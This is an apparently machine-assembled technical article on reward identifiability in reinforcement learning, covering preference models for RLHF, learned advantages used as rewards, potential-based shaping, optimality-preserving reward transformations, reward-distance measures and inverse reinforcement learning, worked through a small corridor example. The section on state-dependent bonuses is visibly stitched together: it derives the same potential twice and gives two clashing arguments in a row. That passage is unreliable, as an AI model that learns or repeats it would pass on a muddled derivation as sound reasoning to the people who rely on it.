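# Reward identifiability and the use of learned advantages as rewards

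## Rewards, advantages and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (such as a robot controller, a game-playing program or a chatbot) learns to act by trial and error. A reward function gives the agent a number after each step, and the training algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. This works well when somebody can write down the reward function, but often nobody can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The paper popularised a method in which people choose the better of two short video clips of the agent, and researchers fit a function to these choices and train the agent with that function as its reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).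 The developers of ChatGPT and several other language models used it with written replies instead of clips.

Fitting the function requires an assumption about how people choose between clips. According to *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026), most of the literature still assumes that people tend to pick the clip in which the agent collected more reward. But people may instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. A chess player comparing two fragments of a game will probably favour the one with the better moves, even if neither reaches checkmate and so neither contains any reward. A function fitted to such answers is closer to an *advantage* function, which scores an action by how much worse it is than the best action available. Does training on this function as if it were a reward still give the right behaviour?

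*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) finds that mistaking a learned optimal advantage for reward does surprisingly little harm if the developer avoids one pitfall. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which a related mistake produces the worst behaviour the environment allows. The two results are compatible, but explaining why requires some definitions.

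### A corridor with two states and a goal

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with the reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The weight on later rewards therefore rises with $\gamma$, from zero at $\gamma = 0$ to the same weight as the immediate reward at $\gamma = 1$.

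Three quantities describe how well a policy does:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The *policy advantage* is $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. An MDP can have several optimal policies, but they all share the same $V^*$ and $Q^*$, and so the same *optimal advantage* $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others.

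An agent is in a corridor with a goal at one end. State $s_1$ is one step from the goal and $s_2$ is two steps away. The agent can move toward the goal or stay where it is, and from $s_1$ it can also go back to $s_2$. Every action, including staying, gives a reward of $-1$. The episode ends at the goal, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

The best plan reaches the goal in one step from $s_1$ and two steps from $s_2$, so $V^*(s_1) = -1$ and $V^*(s_2) = -2$. For any action, $Q^*$ is the step's reward of $-1$ plus the value of the next state. Going back from $s_1$ to $s_2$ therefore gives $Q^* = -1 + (-2) = -3$, and subtracting $V^*(s_1) = -1$ leaves an advantage of $-2$. The advantage is $-2$ because the agent wastes one step going back and needs another to return to $s_1$.

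| State | Action | Lands in | Reward | $Q^*$ | $V^*$ | $A^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_2$ | toward | $s_1$ | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| $s_2$ | stay | $s_2$ | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| $s_1$ | toward | goal | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| $s_1$ | stay | $s_1$ | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| $s_1$ | back | $s_2$ | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

The reward column is constant, so the rewards for individual steps give the agent no guidance. It has to look ahead to learn that moving toward the goal is worthwhile. The advantage column already takes later rewards into account.

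A policy advantage can be positive, whereas an optimal advantage never is. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between moving toward the goal and staying. Its values are then $-2$ at $s_1$ and $-4$ at $s_2$, and moving toward the goal has a policy advantage of $+1$ in both states because it has a higher expected return than the coin toss.

### Fitting a function to comparisons

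The judge sees two *segments*, which are short sequences of states and actions, and either prefers one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the segments were clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair.

To turn answers into a function, give each segment $\sigma$ a score $u(\sigma)$ and let the difference in scores set the odds:

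$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(\sigma_1) - u(\sigma_2))}}$$

This is the logistic choice rule, or Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, estimating a player's chance of winning from the gap in points. The rule describes a judge who is erratic on close calls and reliable on obvious ones. Real judges also make mistakes on obvious pairs, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the judge answers at random.

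Fitting means choosing the scoring function that makes the recorded answers most probable, which amounts to minimising the *cross-entropy loss*

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\Big].$$

Here $\mu = (1,0)$ means the judge preferred the first segment, $(0,1)$ the second, and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ a tie. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the model gave the judge's choice a probability of 88%, and 0.69 if it gave that choice 50%.

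None of this fixes what $u$ is. That is the job of the preference model.

### What the judge might be adding up

The *partial-return model* defines a segment's score as the sum of the rewards collected within it, $u(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The score does not account for what happens after the segment ends or the situation in which it began.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) introduces the *regret model*, which scores a segment by the sum of its optimal advantages, $u(\sigma) = \sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$. The segment's regret is the negative of this sum, so it is zero when every decision is optimal and increases with each suboptimal decision.

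A third candidate, the *bootstrapped-return model*, comes from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024). It sums the reward in the segment and the judge's estimate of the reward that will follow: $u(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{\text{end}})$.

Here are three two-step segments from the corridor, scored in all three ways. The last column supposes that the judge's estimates are correct.

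| Segment | Path | Partial return | Summed optimal advantage | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $s_2 \to s_1 \to$ goal | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Idle | $s_2 \to s_2 \to s_2$ | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Detour | $s_1 \to s_2 \to s_1$ | −2 | −2 | −3 |

Under the partial-return model, a judge is as likely to pick Idle as Direct, which is implausible if the judge knows where the goal is. The regret model gives Direct an 88% chance of being picked over Idle. Idle and Detour have equal regret because each wastes two steps, but the bootstrapped-return model gives Detour a 73% chance of being picked over Idle because Detour finishes nearer the goal.

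When the environment is deterministic and rewards are undiscounted, as they are here, the summed optimal advantage equals the partial return plus the change in optimal value over the segment. For Detour that is $-2 + (-1) - (-1) = -2$. The regret model therefore accounts for both reward and improvement in the agent's position. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car is still on the road but about to hit a brick wall. In the second, it escapes the crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash.

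When outcomes depend partly on chance, a bad decision can turn out well. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins, and regret measures only the decision. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats "change in expected return", which gives credit for the win, as a separate model. The two models are identical when chance plays no part.

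An obvious objection to the regret model is that the judge has to know what optimal play looks like. Assmus and colleagues doubt that people can estimate this when they do not know the best policy. In their own model, the judge only has to guess how the policy being shown would continue. Marklund and Van Roy also describe how a judge's mistaken beliefs can mislead the learner. In their example, the judge wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that leaving the map on the left brings the robot back on the right. The judge therefore prefers clips in which the robot heads left. A learner that has the correct map, and assumes the judge has it too, will conclude that there is something valuable on the left. Still, Knox and colleagues report that the regret model predicted their subjects' choices better than partial return did.

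### The same fit under two names

Knox and colleagues put the partial-return and regret models in a common form in their 2023 paper. Both are instances of

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_t g(\sigma_{1,t}) - \sum_t g(\sigma_{2,t})\Big),$$

where $\sigma_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th step of segment $i$ and $g$ is some function of a single step. Under partial return $g$ is the reward $r$. Under regret it is $A^*$. The data, the loss and the network can be the same in both cases, so calling the output a reward model does nothing to make it one.

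Now suppose the corridor's judge follows the regret model, but a developer assumes the judge follows the partial return model and fits $g$ to a very large number of the judge's answers. The true reward, $-1$ for every action, fits badly because it predicts even odds on every pair of equal length. The values that fit are 0 for toward, $-1$ for stay and $-2$ for back. These are the values in the table's advantage column, so the developer has learned advantages but treats them as rewards.

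The developer can then use $g$ in two ways. *Greedy use of the advantage* means choosing the action with the highest $g$ in each state, without summing over time. The *advantage used as reward* means giving $g$ to a reinforcement-learning algorithm that sums it over the whole episode. A developer who believes the partial return model will use $g$ in this second way.

The pitfall in the 2023 paper comes from the difference between those two uses. Adding the same number to $g$ at every step changes the totals of both segments in an equal-length pair by the same amount, so no predicted probability changes. Such an undetectable addition is called an *offset*. It doesn't affect greedy use, but it can ruin the summed version. For example, adding 2 throughout the corridor makes staying put earn $+1$ a step for as long as the agent stays, which beats reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues knew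 that their method left the level of the rewards undetermined, and they normalised the learned rewards to a mean of zero.

A developer who accepts the regret model can also learn a reward function, rather than just an advantage function, by adjusting $r$ until the $A^*$ computed from it fits the answers. This requires re-estimating optimal values every time $r$ changes.

Marklund and colleagues give an example with a different judge, one who follows the bootstrapped-return model. If the judge compares single transitions out of the same state, the reward collected so far is equal, so the transitions differ only in the value of the state they lead to. Marklund and colleagues fit a reward that depends on the state alone, and prove that the result is the value function $V$ plus a constant. Their environment has a common state that the agent can rarely leave, an intermediate state that gives a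 reward of $-1$ per step, and a final state that gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the common state. The intermediate state has a high value because it is one step from the large reward. An agent rewarded with $V$ stays there indefinitely and collects a true reward of $-1$ per step, the lowest possible average.

An exact optimal advantage would not have rewarded the agent for parking. Staying put leaves the value unchanged and incurs the step penalty, so its advantage is negative, as it is for "stay" in the corridor. The results differ because an advantage subtracts the starting state's value, which a value function does not do. So the optimism of Knox and colleagues does not carry over to every function that accounts for future reward.

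### When two rewards count as the same

No amount of data will single out one reward function, so a claim that a reward is "recoverable" must specify up to which transformations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines this precisely. Let $f(R)$ be everything that unlimited data of some kind would show if $R$ were the true reward. Two rewards with $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ are indistinguishable from that data. The data determine $R$ up to a set of transformations $T$ if the rewards indistinguishable from $R$ are exactly those produced by applying a transformation in $T$ to $R$. For example, when the data are demonstrations by an expert who acts with some randomness, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the indistinguishable rewards as the true reward plus any shaping term built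 from a potential over states.

Ambiguity of this sort is harmless if it makes no difference to the purpose in hand. Write $h(R)$ for what the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The data suffice when

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; h(R_1) = h(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

In the corridor, rewards of $-2$ and $-1$ per step have the same optimal policy, so confusing them does no harm. With a reward of $+1$ per step, the optimal policy is never to arrive, but the partial-return model predicts the same answers for $+1$ as for $-1$ when the segments compared have equal length.

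A change to the reward has *policy invariance* if it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, so that $\Pi^*_{r'} = \Pi^*_r$, where $\Pi^*_r$ is the set of policies optimal under $r$. Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state, has this property in every MDP. Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if, given every possible pair of segments, each compared infinitely often, any reward that minimises the loss has the same optimal policies as the true reward. They prove that the regret model is identifiable in this sense and that partial return is not always.

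### What each kind of evidence can settle

Proofs like that one show what follows if the judge's choices fit a given formula and the data are unlimited, but they cannot show whether any person's choices fit that formula.

Simulations don't assume unlimited data. A program acts as the judge and answers according to a reward function that the experimenters know and the learner does not, so the experimenters can measure exactly how good the learned behaviour is after 100 comparisons or 100,000. The judge still follows a preference model by construction. The synthetic judge used by Christiano and colleagues always chose the clip with more reward, so the learner's success with it is not evidence of how people compare clips. They also ran simulated-robot tasks with 700 answers from a human, and on some tasks human feedback beat training on the true reward. They suggest that people may supply a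 "better-shaped reward". This is only a hint, but it is roughly what one would expect if the answers reflected progress as well as reward.

Testing a preference model on people requires a task whose reward the researchers know. Knox and colleagues used a delivery game on a grid, with $+50$ for reaching the destination and $-50$ for hitting a sheep, and recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Moves in the game were deterministic, so the data could not separate regret from change in expected return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that showing people each segment's regret or partial return, or training them to use one of the two, made their answers closely follow that measure, so the results of a human study depend partly on its instructions and interface.

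The method has been used most on language models, but this use provides little evidence for choosing between the two readings. The judge typically compares two replies to the same prompt, so each segment is a single action. Training treats the exchange as a *contextual bandit*, a one-step decision in which the action does not affect which situation comes next. This amounts to setting $\gamma = 0$. Since there is nothing to sum over time, the best reply is the one with the highest $g$, whether $g$ is a reward or an advantage.

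## Changes to a reward that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Adding 2 to every reward in the corridor ruins the agent's behaviour, but doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Much of the theory about which changes are harmless grew out of earlier attempts to speed up learning by adding bonuses, some of which backfired.

Randløv and Alstrøm described one such failure in 1998. They rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. The corridor has the same loophole if every move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. Going from $s_2$ to $s_1$ then gives a reward of $-1 + 3 = 2$ and going back gives $-1$, so the agent gains 1 on every round trip and can repeat it indefinitely. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell closed the loophole by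 subtracting the bonus when the agent moves away from the goal.

### The shaping theorem

Potential-based shaping adds the following bonus to the reward for each step, where $\Phi(s)$ is the *potential* of state $s$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

To see why this leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities, call the states that the agent visits $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$ and add up the discounted bonuses:

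$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0).$$

Every potential in between appears twice. The step into $x_t$ adds $\gamma^t\Phi(x_t)$ and the step out of it subtracts the same amount, so only the two ends survive. If the process never stops, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then $\gamma^T\Phi(x_T)$ shrinks to zero and the total is $-\Phi(x_0)$. The agent does not choose its starting state, so nothing it does can change this total. Averaging over all the paths that a policy might produce gives, for every policy $\pi$,

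$$V'^{\pi}(s) = V^\pi(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad A'^{\pi}(s,a) = A^\pi(s,a),$$

where the dash marks quantities under the shaped reward. In any given state, all policies lose the same amount. A policy that was better than another by some margin is still better by that margin, so shaping keeps the whole ranking of policies as well as the optimal ones.

In the corridor, the potentials are 1 for $s_2$, 3 for $s_1$ and 0 for the goal, picked more or less at random. There is no discounting.

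| State | Action | Reward | Bonus $F$ | Shaped reward | Shaped $Q^*$ | $A^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_2$ | toward | −1 | +2 | +1 | −3 | 0 |
| $s_2$ | stay | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| $s_1$ | toward | −1 | −3 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| $s_1$ | stay | −1 | 0 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| $s_1$ | back | −1 | −2 | −3 | −6 | −2 |

The step into the goal now has the lowest immediate reward in the table, and it is still the right move. The advantages are the same as before. (The potential $\Phi = V^*$ would have turned the shaped rewards into the advantages themselves.)

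Without discounting, the theorem requires every policy to reach the end of the episode with probability 1. In the corridor, a policy that stays put forever violates this condition, but the potentials still leave the best behaviour unchanged, because that policy's return is minus infinity with or without them.

Shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged can still change how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial $Q$-values come from the potential. Shaping can therefore speed up learning, but a bad potential can slow it down, just as bad initial $Q$-values can. Ng and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the optimal value as the potential. In a grid world where moves succeeded 80% of the time, they used minus the distance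 to the goal, divided by 0.8.

### The potential of the last state

When episodes end, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(x_T)$ remains, and it depends on where and when the episode ended, which the agent partly controls. Suppose $s_1$ also has a trapdoor that ends the episode with a reward of $-5$. Going to the goal gives $-1$, so the agent should go there. But if the trapdoor has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, taking the trapdoor gives $-5 + 10 = 5$ and becomes the best choice. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero prevents this, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and other recent work require.

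A time limit leaves a smaller gap, because it can stop the agent in a state whose potential is not zero. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) works this out for a navigation task with a 324-step limit and a discount factor of 0.99, which together keep the leftover term to at most about 4% of the largest potential.

The same paper shows that a potential can satisfy the theorem and still give bad hints. In its example, the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that the start has potential $-1$. Halfway to the goal, the potential is $-0.5$. Stepping into lava from there ends the episode, which raises the potential to zero and gives a bonus of 0.5, while the best ordinary step gives at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and succeeding yield the same discounted total of bonuses, so an agent that has learned the long-run consequences will not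 be misled, but an agent at the start of training has not learned them yet.

### Potentials that change, and potentials for actions

Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the cancellation in the proof also works if the potential changes during training, provided the amount subtracted on leaving a state equals the amount added on entering it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving a potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of adaptive methods and cautions that the guarantee has extra conditions in modern systems with features such as replay buffers (stores of past experience that the algorithm reuses) and reward normalisation. How fast-changing signals affect the stability of learning remains an open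 question.

Potentials that depend on the action are riskier because they shift the $Q$-values of different actions by different amounts. This can change which action looks best, so the developer has to remove the potentials from the final $Q$-values. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any reward into a potential that depends on state, action and time. In 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can alter the optimal policy. Their own method reduces the bonuses over time so that none remain by the end of training.

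### Bonuses for being in a state

A learned reward can easily contain an extra amount $b(s)$ that depends only on the current state. This looks like a potential, but adding it is not shaping in general, because shaping with a potential $\Phi$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Take the corridor with a discount factor of 0.9 and add a bonus of 2 to every action in $s_1$ and nothing elsewhere. If some potential produced this bonus, the action "stay" in $s_1$ would require $0.9\,\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_1) = 2$, so $\Phi(s_1) = -20$. Moving from $s_1$ to the neighbouring state $s_2$ also earns the bonus, which requires $0.9\,\Phi(s_2) + 20 = 2$, so $\Phi(s_2) = -20$ as well. Staying in $s_2$ would then earn a bonus of 2, but the bonus there is zero, so no potential can produce it.

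$$0.9\,\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_1) = 2, \quad\text{so}\quad \Phi(s_1) = -20.$$

But the step from $s_1$ into the goal, where the potential is zero, would then need a bonus of $0 - (-20) = 20$, and it gets only 2. The full 20 would make up for all the bonuses the agent gives up by leaving. Without it, staying in $s_1$ forever is worth $(-1+2)/(1-0.9) = 10$ and going to the goal is worth 1, so the agent stays. In a one-step decision, the bonus of 2 would be harmless because every action available in the state receives it.

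The same arithmetic explains why a constant offset can change the best behaviour in some tasks but not others. With discounting and episodes that never end, adding $c$ to every reward is shaping with a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. A terminal state must have zero potential, so if the episode can end, shaping would require a much larger bonus on the final step than on the others. A constant offset adds the same amount to every step, so it is no longer shaping. The pitfall that Knox and colleagues found therefore arises in tasks whose episodes can end.

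Hand-made bonuses have the same problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards generated by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favour long episodes or delay completion. A one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which path is best.

### Why no other addition is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved that if a developer knows nothing about the transition probabilities, potential-based shaping is the only addition to the reward that is certain to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

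If the added reward $F$ is not shaping, there are two infinite paths from the same state with different discounted totals of $F$. Suppose the total is 5 higher on the first path. A developer who does not know the environment cannot rule out that the agent can choose only between these two paths and that the second is better by 3 under the true reward. Adding $F$ would then make the first path better by 2.

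Two such paths must exist, because otherwise $F$ would fit the shaping formula. If all endless paths from any given state $s$ had the same total, we could call that total $-\Phi(s)$. The total from $s$ is the first step's $F$ plus $\gamma$ times the total from $s'$, so $-\Phi(s) = F(s,a,s') - \gamma\Phi(s')$, which rearranges to the shaping formula. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force in physics, for which the energy needed to move between two places doesn't depend on the route.

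The original converse assumes that any state might follow any other, but developers usually know more. In a grid world, for example, they might not know where the walls are, but they know that the agent cannot teleport. Jenner and colleagues prove that shaping with bounded potentials is still the only safe addition under such partial knowledge. Their condition is roughly that, whenever a state has two possible successors, the developer cannot rule out that the agent can choose between them.

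### Everything that keeps the optimal policies

A developer who knows the transition probabilities can change the reward in more ways without changing the best behaviour. Skalse and colleagues list these additional changes for a single known environment. The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies every return by the same positive number. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) states that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the objective also includes a bonus for randomness, scaling the reward changes the balance between the reward and the bonus.

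Another such change is *next-state redistribution*. If an action leads to state $A$ or state $B$ with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 10 and $-6$, so swapping one pair for the other doesn't change any policy's expected return. Redistribution also allows any reward on transitions that never happen.

The largest class is that of *optimality-preserving transformations*. A reward $R_2$ belongs to this class, relative to $R_1$, if there is a function $\Psi$ of the state such that

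$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s) \quad\text{for all } s, a,$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal under $R_1$.

$\Psi(s)$ can be read as a proposed value for state $s$ under the new reward, $R_2$. The left-hand side is then the value of action $a$, which is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The condition is that no action has a value above $\Psi(s)$ and that the previously optimal actions have a value equal to it. $\Psi(s)$ is therefore the value of the best available action in every state. Only the optimal value function for $R_2$ has this property, so $\Psi$ must be that function, and the old optimal actions are the new ones. Conversely, if two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function for $R_2$ satisfies the condition as $\Psi$. The class therefore contains exactly the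 rewards with the same optimal policies as $R_1$.

The condition limits how good the suboptimal actions can be, but not how bad they are or how they rank against each other. For example, suppose a junction has three exits, each of which ends the episode, with true rewards of 10, 9 and $-100$. Learned rewards of 10, $-100$ and 9 for the same exits are an optimality-preserving transformation of the true ones, with $\Psi = 10$ at the junction. An agent that finds the best exit does equally well with either reward, but one that settles for the second-best exit under the learned reward gets a true reward of $-100$ instead of 9.

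Preserving the optimal policies is thus a weaker property than preserving the ranking of all policies. Shaping, scaling and redistribution preserve the whole ranking. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy, so preserving the ranking may be prudent, but they leave open exactly which changes preserve it. Their results are for finite sets of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends earlier results on recovering rewards to continuous states and actions.

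### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

The original and shaped rewards in the corridor table differ by as much as 3 on a single move, although they rank all policies identically. Subtracting one from the other would be a poor test of whether a learned reward is accurate. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021). Their measure, EPIC, first replaces each reward with a standard version:

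$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn from one fixed distribution, and $A$ is a random action. If $R$ contains a shaping term, the potentials of $s$ and $s'$ cancel, and so do the average potentials of $S$ and $S'$. EPIC then compares the standard versions by their correlation, which positive scaling does not affect.

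EPIC's random draws can pair states that the agent cannot move between. Jenner and colleagues point out that EPIC can therefore report a large distance because two rewards differ on impossible moves. They propose using only possible moves and choosing, among all the rewards that shaping can produce from $R$, the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the corridor, with all moves weighted equally, this reward is $-1$ for every move except the step into the goal, which gets 0. The original and shaped rewards both reduce to it, so the distance between them is zero.

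STARC, a later family of measures from Skalse and others, removes next-state redistribution as well as shaping, then standardises the scale. Two rewards have a STARC distance of zero when they rank all policies the same way. But removing redistribution requires the transition probabilities, so the distance applies to one environment.

### When the environment changes

Two rewards that are equivalent in the training environment may not be equivalent in another. Suppose an action leads to $A$ or $B$ with equal probability during training, and the true reward is 1 in both cases. A learned reward of $-504$ for $A$ and 506 for $B$ also averages 1, so the two rewards are equivalent in training. If the action leads to $A$ 60% of the time after deployment, the average true reward is still 1, but the average learned reward is $-100$.

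Skalse and colleagues prove that we can choose any target for each state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments, and some reward that is equivalent to the true one in training will have exactly those targets as its expected rewards in deployment. For each such state and action, the learned rewards for the possible next states only have to satisfy two linear equations, one for the training average and one for the deployment average. These equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

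This worst-case example shows that a bad reward can fit the training data perfectly, but not that an algorithm will find it. It also relies on rewards of around 500 to turn a small change in probabilities into a large error. If all rewards lay between $-10$ and 10, moving 10% of the probability from one state to another could change the average reward by at most 2.

The result also depends on the reward taking the next state as an input. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute across next states. Such a reward can still contain shaping, but the shaping is tied to the training environment. Suppose a developer has learned the shaped rewards in the corridor table as a function of state and action, and in deployment someone swaps the controls for "toward" and "stay" in $s_2$. Pressing "toward" now leaves the agent where it is, but the learned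 reward still gives $+1$, so the agent can press it forever. A shaped reward that took the next state as an input would give $-1$, because staying in $s_2$ does not change the potential.

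## What demonstrations can reveal about a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a researcher watches an expert, such as a driver or a doctor, and looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's choices. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell assumed that the expert acts optimally and that the researcher knows the transition probabilities, then asked which reward functions were consistent with the expert's behaviour.

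### The Ng-Russell condition

A policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when the expert could not gain by taking a different action for one step and then returning to $\pi$:

$$Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q^\pi(s,a) \quad\text{for all } s, a.$$

Ng and Russell turned this into a condition on the reward itself. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that it is a list $R$ with one number per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's choices, and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that always takes action $a$. The expert's values satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, so $V = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so the expert's action is optimal if it leads to states with at least as high an average value as any other action does:

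$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

If $R$ is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds whatever the expert did. The condition also holds for any constant reward in a task that never ends, because the rows of $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ both sum to 1 and the constant cancels. Since the inequalities are linear, adding two solutions or multiplying one by a positive number gives another solution.

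Ng and Russell chose among the solutions by preferring rewards that make the expert's action better than the next-best action by a wide margin, and by penalizing large rewards. This gives a usable answer, but the preference comes from the researcher, not the demonstrations.

### What an optimal expert leaves open

The zero reward passes the test because the condition allows actions the expert never takes to be as good as the ones it does take. Suppose instead that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time. Then any action it never takes must be strictly worse, which rules out the zero reward unless the expert takes every available action. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations, the changes that keep the same actions optimal in every state.

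If an expert in the corridor always moves toward the goal, we can infer that staying put is worse, but not whether the penalty for staying is 0.01 or a million.

Recorded trajectories can reveal even less about the reward than the policy does. An expert who starts in $s_1$ goes straight to the goal and never visits $s_2$. These trajectories are consistent with a reward of 100 for moving from $s_2$ to $s_1$, provided that the reward for moving back to $s_2$ is below $-100$.

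### What mistakes reveal

An expert who makes mistakes is more informative, because the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is. Researchers commonly use two models of such an expert. A *Boltzmann-rational* expert takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(A^*(s,a)/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choices are. An *entropy-regularised* expert maximises the return plus a bonus for acting randomly, so its plans take its own future randomness into account. In the corridor, with a temperature of 1 and the true reward of $-1$ per step, the two experts behave as follows:

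| State | Action | Boltzmann-rational | Entropy-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_2$ | toward | 73% | 63% |
| $s_2$ | stay | 27% | 37% |
| $s_1$ | toward | 67% | 42% |
| $s_1$ | stay | 24% | 37% |
| $s_1$ | back | 9% | 21% |

The entropy-regularised expert dawdles because every extra step brings another bonus.

How much of the reward do these percentages contain? For the entropy-regularised expert, the answer follows from the *soft Bellman equation*, which replaces the value of the best action with a smoothed maximum over all actions:

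$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

The expert takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

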